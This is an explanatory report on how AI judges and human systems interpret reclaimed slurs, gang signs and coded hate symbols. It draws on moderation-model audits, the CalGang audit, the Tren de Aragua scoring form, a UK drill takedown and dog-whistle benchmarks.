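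Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat the 59% accuracy of always answering "reclaimed", and both needed a longer prompt with definitions to do it. WildGuard did worst, with an accuracy of 37%. It flagged every reclaimed post, and would have scored about 41% if it had flagged everything.

Chance and Chang found no consistent difference between the general models and the specialised ones. They had expected the general models to do better, on the theory that training for moderation makes a model less sensitive to context. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the model it was built from, while WildGuard did worse than WildChat. Llama 3.1 and Llama Guard 3 were nearly tied, and so were GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation. Which product a platform chooses could therefore matter more to its users than whether that product was built for moderation.

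Some of these errors went against the model's own policy, but others may have resulted from the policy itself. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" for characteristics such as race. An affectionate greeting between friends does neither, so Llama Guard 3 was over-enforcing its policy when it flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates. ShieldGemma's policy is less clear, because it forbids racial slurs but permits positive references to protected groups. A model that flags a reclaimed n-word under that policy may be following it.

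Abuse also went undetected. Omni-Moderation gave many derogatory uses of the b-word a hate score close to zero, so a platform that relied on that score would leave up a good deal of abuse of women.

### What adding definitions changed

Chance and Chang tested whether explaining reclamation in the prompt would stop models from misjudging reclaimed slurs. They ran most of the systems twice, once with a short prompt and once with a longer one. The short prompt asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. The longer one defined both terms, describing reclaimed use as an expression of "pride, camaraderie, or in-group identity", and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur targets.

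The longer prompt, which added definitions, moved GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 closer to the annotators. It made Llama 3.1 and WildChat worse, because most of the verdicts they changed had been right.

The models' stated reasons changed more consistently than their verdicts. Under the short prompt, models wrote about agency and counterspeech for the n-word, community membership for the f-word, and affection or playfulness for the b-word. Under the longer prompt, "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" dominated the reasons for all three. Even "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became one of the most characteristic terms in the reasons for *derogatory* verdicts.

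Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. The models' vocabulary alone is weak evidence for this, because a model that correctly rejects a post might well write that the post shows no pride or camaraderie, and counting distinctive words doesn't distinguish "pride" from "no pride". The definitions' mixed effect on accuracy is better evidence.

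Chance and Chang tested ShieldGemma differently because it takes a policy and returns the probability that a text violates it. They added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. For the b-word, the probability fell further for derogatory posts than for reclaimed ones.

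Chance and Chang say that the new sentence made ShieldGemma more lenient without helping it tell the two uses apart. That seems slightly too strong for the three slurs together, since the drop was twice as large for reclaimed posts as for abusive ones, but it fits the n-word and the b-word. The headline F1 score, which combines precision with the share of reclaimed posts that ShieldGemma recognised, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. That rise exaggerates the benefit, because always answering "reclaimed" would have scored about 0.74 on the same posts. When most posts are reclaimed, a judge can raise its score just by flagging less, which lets more real abuse through.

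Models also had to classify how each post used the slur, choosing from eight categories that included quotation, counterspeech and a memory of hearing the word. No model chose the annotators' category more than about 41% of the time, even when given definitions of all eight. With the definitions, WildChat's agreement with the annotators fell from 28% to 5% because it began to use only three categories, regardless of the post's content.

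### How much weight the audit can bear

The biggest problem with the audit is that the annotators and the models were often answering different questions. The annotators assumed an in-group author, but the short prompt didn't tell the models to do so. An annotator would attribute "Two f-words just moved into number 12" to the new resident and label it reclaimed, while a model could reasonably attribute it to a neighbour, label it derogatory and be marked wrong. Some of the disagreement under the short prompt must come from this difference.

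The longer prompt removed the mismatch, but it also added the definitions and cast the model as an expert in sociolinguistics, so the results don't show which change helped. A third prompt that named the speaker's group but gave no definitions would have separated their effects. The mismatch doesn't fully explain the low scores, though, since no system's overall kappa exceeded 0.30 under either prompt.

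The specialised systems also had to fit labels that they weren't built to produce. Chance and Chang converted their outputs as follows.

| System | What it returns | What counted as "derogatory" |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Whether a request to a chatbot is harmful | A verdict of "harmful" |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe or unsafe, with a type of hazard | A verdict of "unsafe" |
| ShieldGemma | Probability that a text violates a policy | A probability above 0.5 |
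| Perspective | Score for attacks on identity | A score above 0.7 |

The conversion disadvantages WildGuard most, because it was built to judge requests to a chatbot, and a tweet isn't one. Its result is a good reason not to use it on social media posts, but gives little evidence of how well it does its intended job. A model may also flag a post that is unsafe for reasons unrelated to the slur, and the audit would count that flag as a mistake about reclamation.

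Chance and Chang describe Omni-Moderation as a system that returns scores, but also report written verdicts and reasons from it, which they attribute to an "integrated configuration". If a general language model wrote those verdicts, that would explain why Omni-Moderation behaved so much like GPT-4o. Its success with the longer prompt would then not be evidence about the moderation scores that platforms receive.

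The audit also classes Llama Guard 3 as a system that can't be steered. That is doubtful, because a platform could add an exemption for reclaimed slurs to the policy in the model's prompt. The audit left the standard categories unchanged.

The correct labels are also uncertain. Annotators from the same community often disagreed, most of all about the n-word, so its labels are the least reliable. It is also the slur on which the models did worst. Nearly half of the posts come from DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote partly to fool a classifier. Those posts are likely to be harder to classify than ordinary ones, and some were not written by a real in-group speaker.

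Finally, most of the audited models date from 2024, WildChat builds on a 2023 model, and several are small enough to run on a single graphics card. The audit is a fair warning to a platform that still uses one of them, but its scores may not hold for the models of late 2026.

### Results from 2026 models

Results are much better in the closest test of current models. In September 2026, Wang and Song (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*) ran four models from Chinese developers on HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 short test cases. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful cases and on harmless ones) above 95%.

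Models still had trouble with reclaimed slurs. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 13 harmless statements about Black people, 8 of which contained reclaimed slurs. Wang and Song don't give a separate error rate for reclaimed slurs, so it's unclear how common these errors are. MiniMax M3.1 Flash also wrongly flagged 27 of 173 statements that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it, and its reasons sometimes acknowledged the quotation.

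The gap between 95% accuracy and a kappa of 0.30 has several possible causes. The newer models are presumably better, but HateCheck's cases are also short, people wrote them to have one clear answer, and only a small share involve reclaimed slurs. The set has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen it in training. Scores could also fall on real posts, as they did in *HateDay*. Running the 2026 models on Chance and Chang's 300 posts, with the speaker's group stated, would help explain the gap, though the sample is small and more posts would be hard to find. Even MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition to detect reclaimed LGBTQ slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets, had limited data with few reclaimed examples, according to *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), a paper by one of the entrants.

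Definitions had unpredictable effects on the newer models too. One of them, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups. It treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic, the gap narrowed to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be chance. But Hy4 also began to miss 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had caught before, on the ground that the definition didn't list immigrants. A policy that lists the slurs a community has reclaimed could go wrong in the same way, if a model treats every word missing from the list as abuse.

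## What do gang colours and hand signs prove?

Gangs mostly borrow their signs from things that people nearby already wear, draw or say. In Los Angeles the Bloods took red and the Crips took blue. Sureño gangs in California use the number 13 because M, the thirteenth letter, stands for a prison gang called the Mexican Mafia. Other gangs use a street number or an area code, or wear the cap of a sports team whose initial matches their own. Members spell the gang's initials with their fingers, get tattoos of its emblem and post emoji in its colour.

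People outside gangs use the same symbols. Most people in red caps just like the team or the colour, and an area code on a T-shirt usually means the wearer is proud of the town. Fans copy hand signs from music videos. Some teenagers may wear the local gang's colour because refusing would be dangerous. In 2010 a middle school in Schenectady, New York, suspended a 13-year-old for wearing rosary beads, which it treated as gang clothing. The boy said he wore them in memory of his brother.

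Gang signs also do a different kind of harm from hate symbols. A hate symbol attacks people for what they are, while a gang sign is often a message to rivals, who may respond by shooting someone. Mistaking an innocent sign for a gang's can harm someone much more than deleting their post would, because it can put the wearer in a police database or help to deport a migrant. An AI judge may therefore have to decide whether a post is likely to provoke violence, or whether the person in it belongs to a gang. Good evidence on the first question may do little to answer the second.

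### Who saw threats in Chicago tweets

In a Chicago study, local people saw more threats in gang-related posts than outsiders did. *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2022) compared how two pairs of people labelled 1,851 tweets with images. One pair were Black Chicagoans in their twenties, whom a violence-prevention group had picked for their knowledge of local gangs and slang. The other pair were social work students, one Black and one white, who had trained for the task.

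The tweets came from 173 users in the network of Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old who called herself a gang member and a "shooter" and died in 2014. After a close friend was murdered, Barnes had renamed her account with his name and the word "Assassin", which made it both a memorial and a threat.

The two students labelled 2.9% and 4.8% of the tweets as aggressive, while the two local experts labelled 13.4% and 20.3%. In about 95% of the disagreements about aggression, the local experts saw it and the students didn't. The two pairs agreed much more closely about which tweets expressed loss.

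Hand gestures accounted for much of the disagreement between the local experts and the students. The two pairs disagreed about aggression in 19% of all the tweets, but in about 42% of the 572 that showed a hand gesture. The local experts knew that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows allegiance, while "throwing down" the same sign insults the gang. A detector that recognised the sign but not whether it was thrown up or down could mistake a gang's enemy for a member. Gestures caused no extra disagreement between the two students, so hiring more people like them would not have revealed the problem.

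Local knowledge didn't always make the experts stricter. When the pairs disagreed about whether a tweet with a joint in its picture concerned drug use, the students were nearly always the ones who thought it did. The experts also saw loss where outsiders might not. For example, one recognised a handmade card as the kind prisoners send home.

This doesn't prove that the local experts were right. Patton and colleagues did not check whether violence followed the tweets, and with only two people in each group, personal habits could explain some of the difference. The researchers suggest that the experts may have erred towards caution because someone they knew could die if they missed a threat, while the students may have worried about stereotyping Black teenagers. The experts also disagreed with each other about aggression in roughly 29% of the tweets with hand gestures.

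A simple model trained on only 50 tweets used the objects in each picture to predict where students and experts would disagree. Its F1 score was about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for a statistical baseline. A platform could use such a model to find posts that outsiders are likely to misread and send them to someone who knows the area.

### Two reasons to enter a gang database

California police have long treated gang symbols as evidence of membership. Police forces across the state share a database, CalGang, which held records on more than 150,000 people in November 2015. To add someone as a gang member, an officer generally had to find that the person met two of ten criteria. These included having gang tattoos, wearing gang dress, displaying hand signs and frequenting a gang area. A teenager who lived in a gang area and wore the gang's colour could therefore meet two of them.

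The California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) compared the entries for 100 people, 25 from each of four agencies, with the police files behind them. The files lacked adequate support for 131 of the 563 criteria in those entries (23%), and the auditors concluded that 13 of the 100 people should not have been in the database. The table gives the results for the criteria that concern signs and for some others.

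| Reason recorded in CalGang | Reviewed | Unsupported | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest for an offence typical of gangs | 70 | 29 | 41% |
| Seen with documented gang members | 98 | 28 | 29% |
| Gang symbols or hand signs | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| Admitted being a member | 136 | 31 | 23% |
| Gang dress | 33 | 7 | 21% |
| Gang tattoos | 104 | 16 | 15% |
| Seen frequenting gang areas | 63 | 6 | 10% |

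Tattoos look fairly reliable here, but the auditors accepted any tattoo that an officer's notes called gang-related. The 15% is the share of tattoo entries without such a note, and the audit gives no estimate of how often officers misread the tattoos they recorded.

Some of the police reasoning was circular. One Los Angeles entry cited a "reliable informant", but the file mentioned no informant, and the department replied that the reliable source was the officer. The Sonoma County Sheriff's Office defended counting an arrest for possessing ammunition as gang-related by saying that the person arrested was a gang member. Sonoma had also recorded a man as admitting membership, although he had told jail staff that he was not currently in the gang and had asked them not to house him with it. Across the whole CalGang database, the auditors found 42 people whose recorded birth dates made them less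 than a year old when police entered them, including 28 recorded as having admitted to being gang members.

Three agencies admitted using CalGang for employment or military screening, and at least four appeal cases referred to it as support for expert opinions about gang membership. These uses weaken the claim, which police officials made to the auditors, that a listing did people little harm because CalGang only pointed to other records. Sonoma rejected the audit's findings, while the other three agencies accepted its recommendations.

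### Eight points for Tren de Aragua

In March 2025 the Trump administration invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, to deport Venezuelan members of Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison. The Office of the Attorney General's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) includes a form on which officers add up points. Someone with eight or more counts as a member. If someone has six or seven, officers may decide either way after consulting a supervisor and lawyers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Someone with five or fewer should not count as a member "at this time", but officers can reopen the case if they learn more.

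The form gives four points for a tattoo "denoting membership/loyalty" to the gang but doesn't specify which tattoos qualify. According to Michigan Public (2025), federal and Texas agencies have linked the gang to tattoos of trains, clocks, crowns, stars and the Jumpman logo of Air Jordan shoes. Popular Information reported that the guide itself treats the Jumpman tattoo and "high-end urban street wear" as signs of membership. Neither is listed on the form attached to the memo, so the officer has to decide what counts.

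Andry Hernández Romero, a Venezuelan asylum seeker whom the United States sent to a prison in El Salvador, had a crown on each wrist with "mom" and "dad" underneath. Caracas Chronicles' *How Air Jordan Can Land You In a Salvadoran Prison* (2025) reports that an ICE official relied only on these crowns as evidence that he belonged to the gang. On the form, the crowns would score four points if the officer read them as gang tattoos, and none if the officer read them as a tribute to his parents. Four points is too few even for the discretionary band, so if the crowns were the only evidence, the government's own guide advised against treating him as a member.

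But getting from four points to eight isn't hard, because one picture can be counted several times. Suppose a man with a crown tattoo posts a photograph of himself at a party.

| What an officer finds in the photograph | Points |
|---|---|
| A tattoo that the officer links to the gang | 4 |
| Clothing that the officer links to the gang | 4 |
| A hand sign that the officer links to the gang | 2 |
| A social media post displaying gang symbols | 2 |
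| A group photo with two or more known members | 2 |
| Total | 14 |

The form has no rule against counting the same photograph five times, although the five observations are hardly independent. It does require the officer to consult a supervisor and ICE's lawyers before deciding if every point comes from symbols or associations, however high the score. But a single text message to one of the men in the picture would remove that requirement, because communicating with a known member belongs to a different category and adds six points. The *Alien Enemies Act Alert* (2025) from ASISTA, an advocacy group for immigrants, points out that the message could apparently be about anything. Even without a tattoo or hand sign, the message and the group photo total eight points.

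An ICE official told a federal court in March 2025 that officers had not relied on tattoos, hand gestures or social media posts alone. That is consistent with the form, but it offers little assurance because the other evidence can be an ordinary text message.

The memo also stated that people officers had identified as members were not entitled to a hearing, an appeal or judicial review. In April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that they must receive notice and enough time to challenge their removal in court, and in May it found roughly 24 hours' notice inadequate. Neither ruling decided whether the points system identifies gang members reliably. ASISTA warned that few detainees would be able to find and pay a lawyer in time to bring a challenge.

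### A drill song that police wanted removed

Drill is a style of rap, popular among young Black Londoners, in which performers often boast in the first person about local violence, real or invented. In January 2022 London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review a new track by the rapper Chinx (OS), saying that it could lead to retaliation between gangs. According to the Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022), Meta's specialists removed a 21-second clip from an Instagram account that promoted British music. They also removed 52 other posts containing the track, and Meta's matching software later removed 112 more. Meta disabled Chinx (OS)'s account as a penalty for his own post, then permanently deleted the account while the Board's case was pending.

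Meta's rule on veiled threats required two signals: a reference to something such as past violence, and local knowledge suggesting that the reference was threatening now. The lyrics alluded to a shooting in 2017, and the police provided the local knowledge. The Board overturned the removal because it thought Meta needed something more, such as evidence that earlier lyrics had led to violence or a report from the target that he felt endangered. Without that, the Board thought, Meta should have given more weight to how common boasting is in the genre.

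Meta also misunderstood the slang, taking "mash" to mean cannabis and "bun" to mean high, while the Board's experts read them as "gun" and "shot". Meta's reading made the song sound milder than it was, but the company still removed it, which suggests that it gave more weight to the police's account of the lyrics than to the lyrics themselves.

Whether drill causes violence is disputed. Meta cited a think-tank report that linked drill to about a quarter of London's gang murders, but later acknowledged that criminologists had criticised the report. Forty-nine signatories to an open letter accused the report of confusing correlation with causation. The Metropolitan Police's corrected figures show that it made 992 requests to platforms about music in the year to May 2022, all of them about drill, and that the platforms removed content 879 times. An AI judge that learned from those removals could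 easily come to treat the genre itself as a threat.

Meta accepted the ruling and changed some of its procedures. In *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding A Veiled Threat of Violence*, Meta promised to explain its two signals publicly and to re-examine a random sample of government requests. It did not agree to demand detailed evidence from police before acting. It also let users appeal to the Board against decisions made on escalation, which they usually couldn't do before. Meta's *Expanding User Appeals to the Oversight Board* reports more than 200,000 eligible decisions in August 2024 and just over 220 appeals, or about one in 900. Meta doesn't explain why so few people appealed.

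The Metropolitan Police also changed its approach after a review in 2023/24. The unit that reports harmful content no longer searches for it and assesses only what other officers send it. Its referrals of drill and rap videos to YouTube fell from 367 in 2022/23 to 68 in the last nine months of 2024, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Freedom of information request reference no: 01.FOI.25.043550*. YouTube removed all 68. The trend is uncertain, because DJ Mag's *Police are taking down more UK drill and rap videos than ever* reports 1,825 requests to YouTube in a single year, about five times the highest annual figure in the police's later reply. DJ Mag's figure also came from a freedom of information request.

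The unit's factors for judging whether a video is harmful still include whether the people in it are suspected gang members. Wrongly suspecting a performer of gang membership can therefore make a song look more dangerous, and misreading a song can create that suspicion.

### What an AI judge can conclude from a sign

People made the decisive judgments in these American and British cases, and software mostly stored or copied them. AI is common in immigration enforcement, though. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that law enforcement was the most common use of AI at the US Department of Homeland Security in 2025, and that the department's immigration and border agencies use facial recognition extensively. In one update of the department's inventory, MeriTalk counted 38 biometric uses of AI, 30 of which involved facial recognition. But facial recognition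 is used to identify the person in a picture, not to determine what a crown on that person's wrist means.

The Chicago project came closer to reading signs. Its researchers labelled tattoos and hand gestures in pictures, using categories meant for training violence-prevention detectors. This was research, and detecting a gesture does not establish whether it expresses loyalty or contempt. There is much less public evidence of police forces, immigration agencies or schools using AI to infer gang membership from tattoos, clothes or hand signs than there is of them using facial recognition. Such tools may exist, but the deportations of Venezuelans are not evidence of one, since the Tren de Aragua guide is a form that officers fill in and sign.

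An ordinary AI assistant could make the same mistake if a teacher or police officer uploads a photograph and asks whether a tattoo means that its owner is in a gang. If the tattoo is a crown, the assistant could reasonably answer that some agencies associate crowns with Tren de Aragua but that many people have them for other reasons. It would have no basis for calling the person a member. A sign is evidence of membership only to the extent that members display it more often than other people in the same place, and neither the audit nor the points guide gives those rates. The sign may justify looking for independent evidence, such as proof that the person took part in the gang's crimes.

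A moderation classifier usually doesn't need to decide whether someone is in a gang. If someone posts a video of himself throwing down a gang's sign at the grave of one of its members, the taunt could provoke a shooting whether or not he belongs to a rival gang. A father with crowns on his wrists at his daughter's birthday party isn't taunting anyone, so his photograph should stay up even if he seems to be in a gang.

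## How can a judge recognise symbols that only insiders understand?

Someone who uses a coded hate symbol usually wants most people not to understand it. An AI judge that knows only the symbol's everyday meaning will miss the hatred. Teaching the judge the code can make it flag harmless uses, because most people who write 88 or make an OK sign mean nothing hateful by it.

### Two audiences and an excuse

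A coded phrase that only insiders understand is often called a dog whistle, after the whistle that dogs can hear and people can't. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) takes an example from a 2019 speech in which the US senator Josh Hawley called for an end to the "cosmopolitan experiment". Many listeners would hear a complaint about well-travelled elites, while others would hear an old antisemitic label for Jews. Hawley never said "Jewish", so he could deny the second meaning. A judge's task is hard because the sentence fits both readings.

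Some codes replace the name of a group, as "cosmopolitan" can for Jews, while others only show which side the speaker is on. The difference matters to a judge because a code that replaces a group's name can turn a bland sentence into an attack, but a sign of allegiance doesn't change what the rest of the post means. For example, a neo-Nazi with 88 in his username may be writing about his car. Whether that post breaks the rules depends on whether the platform bans signs of support for Nazism or only attacks on people.

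Once outsiders learn a code, speakers can no longer plausibly deny its meaning, and insiders often move to a new one. In 1988, advertising in support of George H. W. Bush's presidential campaign featured Willie Horton, a Black man who had committed rape while on leave from prison. Critics soon denounced the use of Horton's name as a racist appeal. Mendelsohn and colleagues traced the name through speeches in the US Congress and found that its use shifted quickly from very conservative members to more liberal ones. A judge that kept treating the name as a racist code would increasingly have flagged people criticising the advertising.

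Groups don't always abandon a code once it's exposed, though. Neo-Nazis still use the number 88, even though outsiders learned its meaning decades ago, presumably because it also works as a badge for people who don't mind being recognised.

### Five codes and their ordinary uses

| Symbol | Hateful use | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | "Heil Hitler" | A birth year; "love and kisses" in amateur radio; "bye-bye" in Chinese text messages |
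| Triple parentheses around a name | Marking someone as Jewish | A hug in online chat; nested brackets in computer code |
| The OK gesture | "White power" | Approval; a diver's signal that all is well |
| Pepe the Frog | Racist and antisemitic cartoons | Jokes about everyday life |
| Inverted red triangle | Support for attacks by Hamas | Pointing at something; support for Palestinians; remembrance of Nazi prisoners |

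The people a code targets can also reclaim it. After journalists exposed the triple parentheses in 2016, many Jewish Twitter users put them around their own names in defiance. A judge relying only on the original meaning would have treated those users as antisemites.

The OK gesture became a hate symbol partly through a hoax. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan spread the claim that it stood for white power, hoping to fool journalists, and some white supremacists then began using it sincerely. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch made the gesture in court in 2019. In 2020, a utility worker in San Diego lost his job after a stranger photographed his hand hanging out of a truck window. He said he had been cracking his knuckles. A model given only an image of the hand would have had no better basis than the stranger for judging what he meant.

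Pepe the Frog is easier to judge because the frog means very little on its own. Matt Furie drew him for a comic in 2005, and by 2016 racists were posting versions in Nazi uniform. Protesters in Hong Kong used him as a mascot in 2019. A hateful Pepe is usually recognisable by its costume or caption, so a judge can check those instead of flagging every Pepe.

The inverted red triangle has the most disputed meaning of the five. Cohen Montemayor (2025) argues for stricter enforcement in *Policy Advisory Opinion 2025-02-13 Regarding New Cases Involving Symbols*, written on behalf of CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism. Nazi concentration camps used the triangle to mark political prisoners. Since October 2023, Hamas has used it in videos to mark people its fighters are about to attack, and in June 2024 vandals put it on the home of the Brooklyn Museum's Jewish director.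 Cohen Montemayor accepts that the triangle can also express support for Palestinians or just point at something, but recommends that Meta remove, at scale, posts about the Israel-Hamas war that contain it.

That rule uses the topic of a post to decide what the triangle means, but the topic is a poor guide here. People who use the triangle to support Palestinians are probably posting about the war too, as are news accounts that use it to mark a place on a map. One of CyberWell's own examples has much better evidence. Under a video of fighters shooting Israeli soldiers, a user wrote "bulls eye" followed by several red triangles. The comment celebrates the shooting, and a judge that could also see the video wouldn't need a rule about every post on the war.

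Suppose 1,000 usernames end in 88, a neo-Nazi code, but only ten belong to neo-Nazis. A judge that doesn't recognise the code misses all ten. If it learns the code and flags every match, it catches them but also flags 990 other people, many of them born in 1988, so its precision is 1%. To do better, it needs further evidence, such as praise for Hitler in the same profile. A longer code can provide some of that evidence. For example, 1488 combines 88 with a reference to a fourteen-word white supremacist slogan, and it is less likely to be a birth year, though it could still be a house number.

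### What language models knew about dog whistles

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, and tested whether GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, could identify their hidden meanings. When the prompt gave only the term, GPT-3 produced the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers. When the prompt also defined a dog whistle and asked what the term "secretly" meant, the figure rose to 54.3%. For 80.3% of the terms, at least one prompt produced the right meaning, so GPT-3 could often give the hidden meaning but rarely did so unless the prompt mentioned hidden meanings.

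The model's answers were correct 56.0% of the time for the vocabulary of mainstream politics and 29.4% of the time for internet slang. When the researchers asked it to list dog whistles, it produced 45% of those in the glossary. The triple parentheses were the only symbol or emoji among the glossary terms it listed.

Perspective rated hateful sentences as less toxic when a dog whistle replaced the group's name. If it gave too much weight to group names, that could explain both this weakness and its tendency to flag harmless sentences that named a group.

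Using a list of terms to correct the first error would be risky. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that the innocent meanings of many terms in their glossary may be more common than the hidden ones. The glossary includes "bankers", "the Federal Reserve" and "goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jew that antisemites borrowed from Jewish speech.

*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could find dog whistles in 100 sentences, half of which contained one. It compared the models with 62 online crowdworkers.

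| Task | Crowdworkers | GPT-4, no examples | Gemini, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a dog whistle is present | 67% | 85% | 87% |
| Identify it | 49% | 60% | 76% |
| Choose or give its meaning | 47% | 55% | 74% |

The models did better than the crowdworkers, but the crowdworkers were members of the public, not experts on extremism. GPT-4 was much better at detecting that something was wrong than at explaining it, and it sometimes picked out provocative words that weren't coded. A moderator who had to justify a removal would also need the explanation. Only 25 of the 100 sentences used a coded term innocently, too few to show how often a model would flag an ordinary mention of bankers.

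Kruk and colleagues then gave the models an easier task. They supplied a term, its coded meaning and a set of about ten sentences, and asked which sentences used the code. They repeated the question several times and kept only the answers that stayed the same. In the best run, 96.2% of the sentences that GPT-4 marked as coded did use the code.

The *Silent Signals* dataset was built with this method. A sample of about 100,000 passages was drawn from more than seven million on Reddit and in the records of the US Congress that contained a listed term. GPT-4 consistently marked 16,550 of the sampled passages as coded, and the rest were innocent or too uncertain to keep. A filter that searched only for the terms would have flagged all 100,000.

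When the researchers checked 400 of the chosen examples by hand, precision was 85.3%, or 89.4% when they also counted terms whose coded meaning differed from the one in the glossary. Most of the remaining errors involved people who referred to a prejudice without sharing it. In 2001, for instance, Representative Cynthia McKinney warned the House that Muslims feared a war against Islam, and GPT-4 classed her use of "terrorist" as an Islamophobic dog whistle, the same kind of error it made with counterspeech. This precision would be harder to achieve in moderation, because a platform that ignores doubtful cases, as a dataset can, leaves some hatred online.

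### Learning the private language of a forum

Newer models still struggle to separate a group's private vocabulary from everyday words. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) used posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and from a forum for incels, men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. The researchers asked seven models whether particular words belonged to each forum's private vocabulary. The best model, Llama 3.3, had an F1 score of 80.0% for the incel forum and 64.4% for Stormfront.

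Fuller instructions raised those scores by about ten percentage points. When given posts in which the word appeared, most models recognised more of the private vocabulary but also wrongly included more ordinary words. The same posts were very useful for defining words that experts had already confirmed as private vocabulary. With ten posts as context, 90.3% of Llama 3.3's definitions of incel terms were correct, compared with 44.7% without any. A platform could therefore use a model to explain unfamiliar words to reviewers well before it could trust the model to decide which words are private vocabulary.

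Private vocabulary isn't necessarily hateful. One of the incel posts that de Kock and colleagues reproduce uses several insider words to recommend going to the gym. The experts who labelled the words asked whether seeing one in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think the writer belonged to the group. Such a word is therefore evidence of membership, but it doesn't establish that a post attacks anyone.

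*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and a small Llama model on written reports of antisemitic incidents. Both models had a limited understanding of antisemitic symbols and their history. Definitions in the prompt helped with antisemitic tropes, and helped most with events that depended on rhetoric. Worked examples helped more with actions such as assault, which need less interpretation.

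### Scoring the same scene with and without local knowledge

Many codes are familiar in one region and almost unknown elsewhere. *CuRSE-Bench* measures how much a judge gains from regional knowledge. To build it, Jang and colleagues began with 1,452 symbols, practices and scenes. At least two independent sources had documented the harmful meaning of each. Two student researchers checked each entry, and at least one of them was a native speaker from the region.

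A language model then turned the entries into prompts for everyday scenes, such as a baseball cap embroidered with 1488. Native speakers reviewed every prompt and kept only those they considered harmful in their region. The benchmark also includes 2,648 controls whose harm anyone could recognise, such as a hooded figure pointing a gun at a shop clerk.

When Qwen3.5-27B, the model that scored the prompts, played an anthropologist from a region, it also received a short description of that region's history, taboos and codes. The table compares its scores out of 10 with and without knowledge of the prompt's own region.

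| Prompts | Mean harm with local knowledge | Mean harm without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,709 culture-specific | 7.74 | 6.92 | +0.82 |
| 2,648 controls | 6.63 | 6.65 | −0.02 |

The controls did not rise, so playing an anthropologist did not simply make the model harsher. The difference was largest for North American prompts, at 1.25 points, and smallest for European ones, at 0.55. Jang and colleagues attribute the small European difference to far-right codes so widely documented that a judge can recognise them without local knowledge.

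Jang and colleagues also tested whether the regional knowledge mattered, or only the instruction to act as an expert and look for hidden meanings. They rescored the East Asian prompts and changed only the regional description. The East Asia judge averaged 7.67 with the East Asian description and 7.16 with the European one, while a judge with no regional knowledge averaged 7.45. The judge with the European description was still playing an East Asian expert who looked for hidden meanings, so the role can't explain why the East Asian description scored higher. Jang and colleagues suggest that the wrong region's codes drew the judge's attention to symbols that weren't there.

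The right knowledge added only 0.22 points in this test, though, compared with 0.95 for the same region in the main experiment, and the wrong knowledge subtracted 0.29. A platform that gave its judges everywhere the same guide to European hate symbols could therefore do worse in East Asia than if it had given them no guide.

A simpler change, reminding judges to consider coded meanings, might help them catch some of the harm they miss. In a pilot with 120 prompts, Jang and colleagues gave every judge this reminder and also told the regional judges not to inflate their scores. The advantage of local knowledge disappeared, and the regional judges scored slightly lower than the one without it. Both changes contributed, so the pilot doesn't show how far a general reminder can replace local knowledge. But it is consistent with the GPT-3 result, in which the model gave many hidden meanings only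 when prompted for them.

The effect also varies between models. On the East Asian prompts, regional knowledge raised GPT-5.5's scores by 0.58 points, but it also raised them by 0.25 on the controls, so part of the increase was general harshness. Gemini 3.5 Flash was more selective, with scores rising by 0.82 on the East Asian prompts and 0.18 on the controls. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the eight models compared, showed almost no effect, perhaps because it had too little cultural knowledge to draw on. Filters used with image generators missed most of the culture-specific items.

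The benchmark's main limit is that it measures how often a judge misses harm, but not how often it wrongly flags an innocent use. This is because it excludes contested symbols, so every item is harmful in its target setting. For example, one of the North American prompts describes a man resting his hand on a café table with his fingers in a casual circle, apparently the OK gesture. The benchmark treats that scene as hateful, so a judge does well by giving it a high score. But the same description fits many harmless photographs, and a judge that gave all of them a high score would do equally well on the benchmark.

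This also makes the score of 6.92 hard to interpret. It is high for scenes that are supposed to look unremarkable to outsiders. The judge may have recognised many of the codes without help, or it may have scored the scenes too high because it was given a category of harm and had to rate how strongly each scene fitted it. Scoring innocent versions of the same scenes would help distinguish these explanations.

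### Memes that need both the picture and the caption

A meme can carry a hidden meaning without an established code, because a harmless picture and a harmless caption can be cruel together. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language models on 500 memes, half of them hateful, from a public set that Facebook released in 2020. The set includes harmless memes that look hateful to anyone who considers only the picture or only the words.

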